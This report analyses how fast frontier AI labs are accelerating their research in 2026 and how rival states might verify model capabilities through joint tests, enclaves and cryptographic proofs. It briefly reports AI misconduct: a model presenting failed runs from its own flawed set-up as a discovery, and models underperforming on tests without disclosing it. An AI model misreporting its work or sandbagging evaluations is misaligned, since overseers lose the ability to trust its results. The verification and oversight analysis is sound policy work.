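In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff marked the results against the checklist they would use for a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist items on average.

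Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though their ECI scores are almost equal. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

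A model that scores 82% is further from replacing a researcher than it looks. If a report has to get 20 things right and the model has an independent 82% chance of getting each one right, about one in 50 of its reports will be fully acceptable. At 98%, about two in three would be. So a model could quickly become much more useful on its own while its score rose by only 16 points.

In the October round, the checklists caught a failure by GPT-6 Astra, which Hong and colleagues had asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra gave those models too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models' abilities. The code ran correctly, but an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

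Whoever writes a benchmark has usually already done the part of the research that needs judgement, by choosing the question, collecting the data and deciding what counts as success. The remaining work mostly has checkable answers, and reinforcement learning improves models most easily on that kind of work.

Models with weak judgement can still be useful to a laboratory with good human researchers, who can choose the experiments and leave AI to run them. A state could therefore greatly accelerate its research with models that fail Epoch AI's test. A trigger that depended on AI doing research unaided would come too late for a rival that fears the acceleration itself. METR (2026) similarly criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

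### Measuring the research itself

To measure acceleration, evaluators have to look at how the laboratory works. The cleanest method is to let programmers use AI on some randomly chosen tasks and forbid it on others. When METR did this in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR tried again with newer tools, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it found it hard to time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) calls the resulting data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

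Surveys are easier to run but less informative. METR thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR then examined Anthropic's research much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment. It showed the team internal records on training, computing power and staffing, along with the scores of its unreleased models.

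The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though not everyone on the team agreed, and a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

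By November 2026 there were at least five answers to the question of how much faster Anthropic was working:

| Factor | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | How much faster staff felt at their own work | Staff voted with emoji in informal polls |
| 8 | Code shipped per engineer | AI writes longer code, some of it barely useful |
| 2.5 | A researcher's output, on Kwa's estimate | Assumes that coding was half the job |
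| 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's index scores | Ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods |
| 1.4 | Growth in index scores with all developers' models included | May not describe any single company |

Most of these can be true at once. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is roughly right, one would expect staff to work 12 times as fast while models improve twice as fast. But if a treaty set its trigger at "a doubling of research speed" without specifying the measure, two governments could disagree by a factor of eight.

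### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's team made a subjective guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose by 90%, AI would be responsible for a rise of about 72%, or a factor of 1.7. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

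Alternatively, Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late and been catching up since. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's scores rose by 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, while Anthropic's rose by 15 a year between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A slow start would make Anthropic's later progress look like acceleration. If its earlier rate had been 36% higher, its recent progress would count as an acceleration by a factor of 1.4, the same as METR's figure for all developers combined. METR accepts that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress, but offers another explanation for the gap, that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

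Besides reinforcement learning, larger models may also explain the jump in early 2026. Todd suggested this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and doubted that AI's help with research explained it. Larger models would produce a single step up, after which progress would return to its old rate. The gains from catching up on reinforcement learning should also end once a company has caught up.

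*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public record is consistent with a single step. The results from unreleased models are not consistent with one, because they continued the faster trend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This seems to me to favour METR's view of the present, though METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the trend first changed. This is a problem for a rival government, which could not have known about the models that provided the deciding evidence.

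Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organization.

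By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors rather than building them alone. The company's research may have changed in those weeks, or AI may have contributed a lot without changing the overall trend. A foreign intelligence analyst could not tell which from the two public statements alone.

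### Anthropic's three measurements

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic proposed that all leading developers publish the same figures about their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things and gives a snapshot of each from inside the company:

- how much of its AI research AI does;
- how well people oversee what AI agents do on its systems;
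- how it divides its computing power between uses.

AI's share of the research is the measure closest to what a rival wants to know. Anthropic wants to see when AI moves from collaborating with people to leading, for example by deciding which direction research should take. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027. But the share depends on how one weighs different kinds of work. If AI writes 95% of the code and people make every decision about what to build, a state could honestly report a share of 95% or of almost nothing.

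The figure for oversight would do little to reassure a state that fears its rival's lead, because good oversight makes the rival's AI more useful to the rival.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. That is true of total compute, but how it is divided between uses is much harder to check. If a state moved half its chips from serving customers to research, its rival would urgently want to know, but the state's total compute would not change.

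### A trigger that a company has already declared

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that is close to a trigger. According to Cotra, the company crosses it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

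Within three months, Anthropic went from denying that it had crossed this line to declaring that it had:

- In its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.
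- In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its line.
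- On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not because of what it had observed from current ones.

The word "expect" makes for a good trigger because it lets a company act before the danger arrives. But it would be nearly impossible to enforce between states, because the expectation exists only in the owner's forecasts, and a government that did not want to declare could produce a more modest forecast.

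Waiting to observe faster progress in index scores would be slow. Suppose a programme that normally gains 15 index points a year doubles its pace. The extra progress would take almost five months to reach six points, about the width of the uncertainty in a single model's score. By then the programme would have made as much progress as it used to make in nearly ten months.

The condition that AI must cause the speedup would also suit a rival government badly, because it has little reason to care whether AI or extra chips produced the other state's lead. In one of Kwa's examples, computing power grows eightfold in two years and AI raises researchers' output 3.5 times. On Greenblatt's rule, research would then run about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a factor of two. A treaty would do better to set its trigger on the total speedup.

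### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to limit the speed of AI progress directly. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed that evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

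In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its successors without people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

A limit on the speed of AI progress has an advantage over a limit on ability, because two rivals would not have to agree on where the AGI threshold lies. If both kept to the old pace, a six-month lag would continue to mean six months of progress at that pace, rather than a year's or five years' worth. They would still need a measure of ability that covered each side's unreleased models, since a state could secretly break the limit.

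Like MIRI's freeze, a speed limit would preserve the existing gap. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which would make his proposal even harder for Beijing to accept. Some Americans are sceptical for a different reason. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's own race to the front pushes other companies to race too, and Beijing could make the same argument about the United States.

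### Why the best evidence stays secret

METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but only a minority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted the rest to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The remaining evidence included index scores, which outsiders can partly reconstruct by testing released models. The material METR saw included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and forecasts for a future model.

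The redactions also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration in the coming year. The dispute about compute and diminishing returns depends on whether such an obstacle exists, but the public cannot see METR's reasons for its conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. He is probably right, because a measurement that explains why one laboratory is speeding up also gives others much of what they need to do the same. Chip counts reveal much less because they contain little information about what the chips achieve.

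States would have the same reason for secrecy as companies, since a rival that learns what is holding them back can try to get ahead. The greater danger for states is preventive sabotage. A government that learns that an enemy's programme is short of experimental chips, or depends on a few dozen researchers, knows where sabotage would do the most damage.

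## Running a test jointly with a rival state

A joint test would have to give a rival reliable results about a model without revealing how to build one or where to attack the programme. American and Soviet scientists did something similar when they measured nuclear yields in the Joint Verification Experiment, but they measured only one physical quantity, with equipment that both sides understood. No two rival states have announced a joint test of an advanced AI model. The nearest precedents are exercises between friendly governments and outside evaluators' work inside American companies.

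In this section, the host is the state that owns the model, and the visitor is its rival. As in the earlier example, their treaty sets the trigger at 50% success on tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The host would normally want its model to score low, and the visitor would want it to score high.

### Writing the tasks and keeping them secret

Whoever writes the tasks can influence the result without cheating. Because models are weak at judgement, the host, wanting a low score, would submit 40-hour tasks that need a lot of it, and the visitor, wanting a high score, would submit 40-hour programming jobs. If each side writes half the tasks, the two biases partly cancel. The states could measure the remaining bias by first running all the tasks on an open-weight model. If that model solved 12 of the visitor's 20 tasks and four of the host's 20, negotiators would know before the real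 test that the visitor's tasks were easier.

Someone also has to time people on the tasks. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, two timings for each of 40 tasks would cost only $160,000, but as many as 80 people would have seen a secret task. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels, and lets only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. That works for colleagues who answer to one organization, but a joint team would answer to two governments, so it would be safer for each side to keep its half of the tasks to itself until the day of the test.

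Each side could give the other a digital fingerprint of its tasks in advance, which would expose any later change. The visitor could then load its tasks onto the test computer in encrypted form, but the host would be running its best model on instructions its engineers had never read, and a hostile task might extract secrets from the model. To reduce this risk, the visitor could bring 25 tasks and let the host open and discard any five. If one were rigged, the host would have only a one-in-five chance of finding it, so the test computer would also have to be cut off from every network.

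### Running the model

The host will not let the visitor run the model on the visitor's computers, because that would mean handing over the weights. If the model runs on the host's computers, the visitor cannot tell which model is answering. The best compromise is probably a small sealed cluster on the host's territory that both sides have examined. A model with a trillion parameters stored in 8-bit numbers takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each. The cluster could therefore be small enough to guard around the clock.

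Elicitation is harder to share. The host's engineers know how to get good work out of their model but have a reason to hold back, and the visitor's engineers, who have a reason to try, don't know how. Even honest teams can get different results. In the earlier example, two of them measured horizons of 25 and 64 hours for the same model.

The visitor's engineers would need days or weeks with the model to tune a scaffold properly, and they would learn a great deal about the model in that time. They could instead build a scaffold at home with their own models and require the host to run it unchanged alongside the host's own scaffold. The higher of the two scores would count, but it would probably still be somewhat low because nobody would have tuned the visitor's scaffold to the host's model.

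### Choosing what to release

The exact score, such as 23 out of 40, would help the visitor estimate how far ahead or behind it is. The visitor would learn less from a range, and least from hearing only whether the score was above or below the trigger. Even that protects the host only if the parties fix the trigger and limit the number of tests. If the visitor could move the trigger between tests, it would need at most six answers to find the exact score among the 41 possible ones, as long as the model performed the same each time.

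Now suppose that the two states seal 40 tasks, 20 from each side. A program in the cluster releases "above" if the model solves at least 20 and "below" if it solves fewer. If the tasks are a fair sample of 40-hour work, a model that can do a proportion *p* of such work solves exactly *k* of them with probability

$$P(k) = \binom{40}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{40-k}.$$

The chance of a wrong answer is the sum of the probabilities on the wrong side of the line. The horizons below are calculated with a slope of 0.6, as before.

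| True success rate | 50% horizon | Correct answer | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 hours | Below | 0.6% |
| 40% | 25 hours | Below | 13% |
| 45% | 32 hours | Below | 32% |
| 55% | 50 hours | Above | 21% |
| 60% | 64 hours | Above | 7% |
| 70% | 106 hours | Above | 0.2% |

A test of this size can separate a 15-hour model from a 106-hour one almost perfectly, but it is unreliable near the limit. A model with a true horizon of 32 hours would score above the limit about one time in three, and its owner might face inspections, or worse, because of bad luck. False alarms are more likely than misses because a score of exactly 20 counts as "above". Negotiators could argue at length over whether to require 21 instead, which would cut the false alarm rate for the 45% model from 32% to 21% but let the 55% model go undetected 32% of the time.

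More tasks would reduce the error. Cutting it to about 5% for models at 45% and 55% would take roughly 270 tasks. Timing each task twice would take 540 working weeks and cost just over a million dollars, and many more people would see the tasks.

A middle band would require fewer tasks. The program could release "above" for 25 or more solutions, "below" for 15 or fewer, and "retest" for anything in between. The 45% model would then get a false "above" on its first test only 2% of the time. But it would need a retest 77% of the time, which would use another 40 secret tasks and reveal to the visitor that the model was close to the line.

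### Settling disputes

The retest needs new tasks. If the first 40 happened to suit the model, they will suit it again, so repeating them corrects only for luck in individual attempts.

Other disputes would concern whether a task was broken or whether the scoring program rejected a good answer. To settle those, somebody has to read the task and the model's work, which both sides wanted to keep secret. The parties could store the records under two keys, one held by each side, and agree beforehand on a few scientists from other countries who may read them. They could also set up a body to discuss disputes in private, like the Standing Consultative Commission that the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 for suspected breaches of their missile agreements.

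The treaty would also need to specify what happens if the host refuses to unlock the records or take a retest. Counting a refusal as "above" would be harsh, but otherwise a host that expected to fail could avoid that result by refusing.

### What governments have tried together

In 2024 several governments' AI safety institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes its first exercise, a proof of concept for its opening meeting in San Francisco that November. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the exercise, which tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether its answers stuck to a text it had been given.

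The second exercise is the most useful precedent for a test in two languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The institutes tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, followed safety rules in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. People and an AI judge both marked the answers, and the level of agreement between them varied. If American and Chinese testers each used an AI judge in their own language, they could get different scores for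 equally good work.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The institutes tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. They used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores.

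These exercises show that institutes in different countries can agree on methods. They are weak evidence that rivals could do the same, because the members are mostly partners and had little to hide from each other when testing public models with public tasks. China does not belong to the network. Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, and that July the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, so those two included neither of the leading AI powers.

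American and Chinese scientists meet unofficially, for instance at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but those meetings have produced joint statements and no joint tests. Each government can already test the other's public models on its own. In September 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, published results for DeepSeek models it had downloaded. The governments would need a joint test only for models that a state has not released.

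### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

Evaluators got access to unreleased models inside two American companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff desks, company computers and access to internal tools much like its own risk assessment teams have. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it made this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

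These terms were better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review that began before the announcement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto and can demand redactions only in set categories, but it decides what belongs in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR writes that the company could remove any non-public information from its November assessment, which is a wider right than the October terms give.

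OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations, all but one of them non-commercial or safety-focused evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access". The actual terms were narrower, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only.
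- OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models.
- Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full report.

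Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee.

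In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that limits on its access might prevent it from determining whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

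The companies set these limits for evaluators whom they had chosen and had mostly worked with before. A rival state's inspector would get much less:

| What some evaluators had in late 2026 | Whether a rival's inspector could have it |
|---|---|
| Internal tools and a desk in the office (METR at Anthropic) | No, because the tools give access to current research |
| Source code, training data and partly trained models (OpenAI's assessors, as each project requires) | No, although software could compare files and report whether they match |
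| The model's raw reasoning (Transluce at OpenAI) | Only inside a sealed cluster, because the rival could train its own models on it |
| Conversations with approved staff (Apollo at OpenAI) | Perhaps, with the host's officials present |
| Tests of unreleased models (Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI) | Yes, or the test would miss the models that matter most |

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would defeat the purpose of a treaty, since those are the models whose results a rival most needs. States already have the host's power to approve inspectors when the inspections are nuclear, and in 2023 Iran used it to exclude several of the most experienced inspectors. A rival would not be satisfied with a dispute procedure that ends with the host's own board.

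Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal may help domestic regulators, but it would not make Anthropic more willing to let a Chinese inspector work inside the company.

### Enclaves, attested audits and proofs

Technical aids could replace some of the access a host would refuse. They differ greatly in cost and in what the visitor has to trust.

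A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts what it is working on, which is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or changing it. The processor can also sign a certificate that identifies the software it is running. Cloud companies already sell enclaves, and H100 chips support them. In published benchmarks, running a language model in an enclave slowed typical queries by less than 7%.

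An attested audit runs a whole test inside an enclave. The host loads its encrypted model, the visitor loads its encrypted tasks, and the enclave runs a scoring program that both sides have read. The enclave then releases the result with a certificate containing the fingerprints of the model, tasks and program. This is very close to what a joint test needs, but so far researchers have built only prototypes, with small open-weight models.

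The weakness is that the host holds the machine. In October 2025 university researchers extracted the certificate-signing keys from Intel's server enclaves with equipment that cost under $1,000. A host with such a key could forge a certificate for a test that never happened. Guards from both countries could watch the machine to prevent this. Beijing would also object that American companies make the chips and issue the keys, and guards could not resolve that.

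Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The host first publishes a commitment, a small file that ties the host to one set of weights without revealing them. It then supplies each answer with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it, which the visitor can check on its own computers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. The company's prototype, FlashProve, works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

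*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the measured speed and proof size. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and it covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens a second, which is about 72 times slower per chip than running the model normally, and 94 times slower at the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 megabytes, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

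If a model used five million tokens on each of 40 tasks, the total would be 200 million. Proving all of them would take one H100 three weeks, or 100 of them about five hours. The proofs would fill 3.7 terabytes, and a machine checking 24 at a time would need two days. These are minimum figures, because later steps in a long task depend on everything before them and so take more computation to prove, and a leading model probably has more active parameters. A government could still afford this. It could also ask for proofs of a random 1% of the requests, which would take a single chip about five hours and would almost certainly expose a host that had switched models for a tenth of all requests.

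FlashProve is still a prototype. Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and working code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Most systems of this kind also require the checker to know the model's design, though not its weights, and a state might consider the design secret. A proof also does not show that the committed model is the host's best.

### How a joint test could fail

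A host that got hold of the visitor's tasks could prepare its model for them. The gap between the model's results on the visitor's half of the test and on the host's half would then be wider than the trial with the open-weight model had suggested. If the halves were equally hard, a model at the trigger with no such preparation would show a gap of eight or more solutions less than 2% of the time. Nobody would see the gap if the cluster released only "above" or "below", so the program should also be able to release "void" when the gap is too wide. If both halves leaked, there would be no gap, and the leak would show only if the model did noticeably better or worse on fresh tasks.

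Weak elicitation is easier to detect. If the model solves 8 tasks with a budget of 5 million tokens each and 14 with 50 million, its score is still rising and the smaller budget is too low to show what it can do. If the visitor's untuned scaffold beats the host's own, the host has probably not tried very hard. Sometimes the evidence will come only after release, when the model does things for users that it could not do in the test. Models can also underperform without disclosing it, as OpenAI reported in November 2026.

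No test can reveal a stronger model that the host has kept back. The visitor would have to look for other signs, such as chips whose use the host cannot account for, or military and commercial products that perform better than the tested model should allow. If a host's model tests below the trigger in March and the host releases one far above it in April, the host would need to explain the difference, though a successful last month of post-training could be the true reason.

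Finally, a state trying to pass the trigger could use a good test to train its models. Reinforcement learning needs difficult tasks with reliable scoring programs, and the visitor would be bringing 20 of them. If the host copied them, its next model might improve sharply at the tested skills before the visitor noticed. Encrypting the tasks and wiping the cluster afterwards would reduce this risk. Using public tasks would remove it, but models may already have trained on those. Even if the tasks stay secret, asking to test whether a model can design better submarine sensors, for example, would tell the host that the visitor thinks this may be possible.

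## Combining the measures in an agreement

Each of the four measures passes some of the seven tests for a proxy and fails others. The last column covers both tests of AI research ability and measurements of how fast a laboratory is working.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Task horizon | AI research tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows danger | Poor: better methods get more from each operation | Fair: misses post-training | Good: covers all training, but mostly for software | Good: closest to what makes a lead grow |
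| Warns in time | Good: known before a run starts | Fair: known before post-training | Poor: needs a nearly finished model | Poor: a faster pace takes months to show |
| Rival can check it | Fair: large clusters are visible, small ones are not | Fair: needs the real base model | Fair: depends on the host's effort | Poor: needs a view of the laboratory at work |
| Reveals little else | Good: shows scale, not methods | Fair: shows how good the methods are | Fair: can be a yes or a no | Poor: shows what holds the programme back |
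| Hard to game | Fair: a cheat has to hide chips or misreport their use | Poor: easy to worsen on purpose | Poor: the host can hold back | Poor: depends on the host's own records |
| Keeps its meaning | Poor: loosens every year | Fair: ability at a given loss still rises | Fair: hours last, but tasks run out | Poor: the baseline is open to dispute |
| Both sides read it alike | Good: once they fix the counting rules | Fair: needs one text and one unit | Fair: needs the same tasks, tools and budget | Poor: one company's figures ran from 1.4 to 12 |

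Compute and AI research tests have almost opposite strengths and weaknesses. Compute would score highest if negotiators added up the marks, but choosing a measure that way would be a mistake, because two governments can agree completely on a number that no longer reflects the danger.

### A different duty for each measure

A treaty could use several measures and attach a different duty to each. Kaplan wants companies to use a set of measures, and Larsen and colleagues would make a loss limit one part of a larger regime. Between states, the duties could follow Heim and Koessler's advice that cruder measures should have milder consequences:

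- Training compute decides which runs a state has to declare.
- Pretraining loss or task horizon decides when the two states have to consult.
- Evidence of AI research acceleration leads to an inspection, then to a pause if the inspectors confirm it or the host keeps them out.

The compute threshold for declaring a training run would have to be low. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold of 10²⁶, as in California's law, would therefore miss many of the models that a rival most wants to know about. At 10²⁵ or below, states would have to declare many harmless runs, but each declaration would require only some paperwork. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a compute threshold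 can also be a processing speed, in FLOP per second. If states declared their large clusters as well as their runs, the register would include chips used for experiments or for running finished models.

Crossing either line should be enough to trigger consultation, since loss reflects better pretraining and task horizon reflects better post-training. The consultation line also has to be low enough that the states have time to talk. Suppose that both states fear a model with a task horizon of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, and would need six months to agree on a response. If task horizons double every four months, the consultation line has to be one and a half doublings lower, at about 350 hours. The thresholds have to be this high because the best model's horizon was already about 12 hours in February 2026, and at that rate of doubling it would have reached nearly 70 hours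 by December.

Testers have already run short of hard tasks at lengths much shorter than the treaty's limit, so the treaty should count a model that solves almost every task in the test suite as exceeding that limit.

The third duty depends on evidence that a laboratory would want to keep secret, so a rival would have to start from outside signs, such as how quickly scores on the joint tests rise. Faster progress takes months to show clearly in those scores. An early rise therefore justifies asking for an inspection, but not making a state stop work.

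### The case for one simple line

A state can find many points to dispute in a treaty with three duties and four measures. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the appeal of something simpler in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two could not communicate, and a majority chose Grand Central Station. Its only great advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Schelling later applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies can settle on using no poison gas without discussing it, but if they allow some gas, they have to work out how much and where.

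A single compute limit has some of that simplicity. Officials could easily remember a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a president could explain it to the Senate in a sentence. A breach would also be hard to excuse, while a state that failed a joint test could blame the tasks or the scaffold. A focal point only has to be obvious to both sides. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, for example, did not come from seismology. Hooker's complaint that no scientific argument favours 10²⁵ over some other number therefore matters less here.

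A compute limit for AI has to fall as methods improve. Scheduled threefold cuts would take it from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ and then 1.1 × 10²⁴, numbers that few politicians will remember. A tenfold cut every two years would keep the numbers round, but better methods would effectively loosen the limit about ninefold before each cut.

The layered treaty could also have a simple rule that any undeclared run above the compute line is a breach, whatever the model can do. Inspectors who found such a run would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

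### How often an alarm would be true

Any trigger will sometimes go off for a harmless programme. Suppose that 5% of the programmes under review are near the AGI threshold, and that a trigger goes off for 90% of those and 10% of the others. Of 10,000 programmes reviewed, 500 are near the threshold and 9,500 are not. The trigger correctly goes off for 450 of the first group and falsely for 950 of the second, so about a third of the 1,400 alarms are correct.

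Now suppose that the treaty requires action only when two triggers both go off, and that their errors are independent. Both go off for 81% of the dangerous programmes (90% of 90%) and for only 1% of the others. About four in five alarms are then true, but the treaty misses 19% of the dangerous programmes, compared with 10% with one trigger.

Real proxies share some of their errors. If each trigger goes off with probability *q* and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the chance that both go off is

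$$P(\text{both}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

For dangerous programmes *q* is 0.9, and for the others it is 0.1. The table assumes the same correlation in both groups.

| Rule | Dangerous programmes caught (of 500) | False alarms (of 9,500) | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Either of two independent triggers | 495 | 1,805 | 22% |
| Both, independent | 405 | 95 | 81% |
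| Both, correlation 0.2 | 414 | 266 | 61% |
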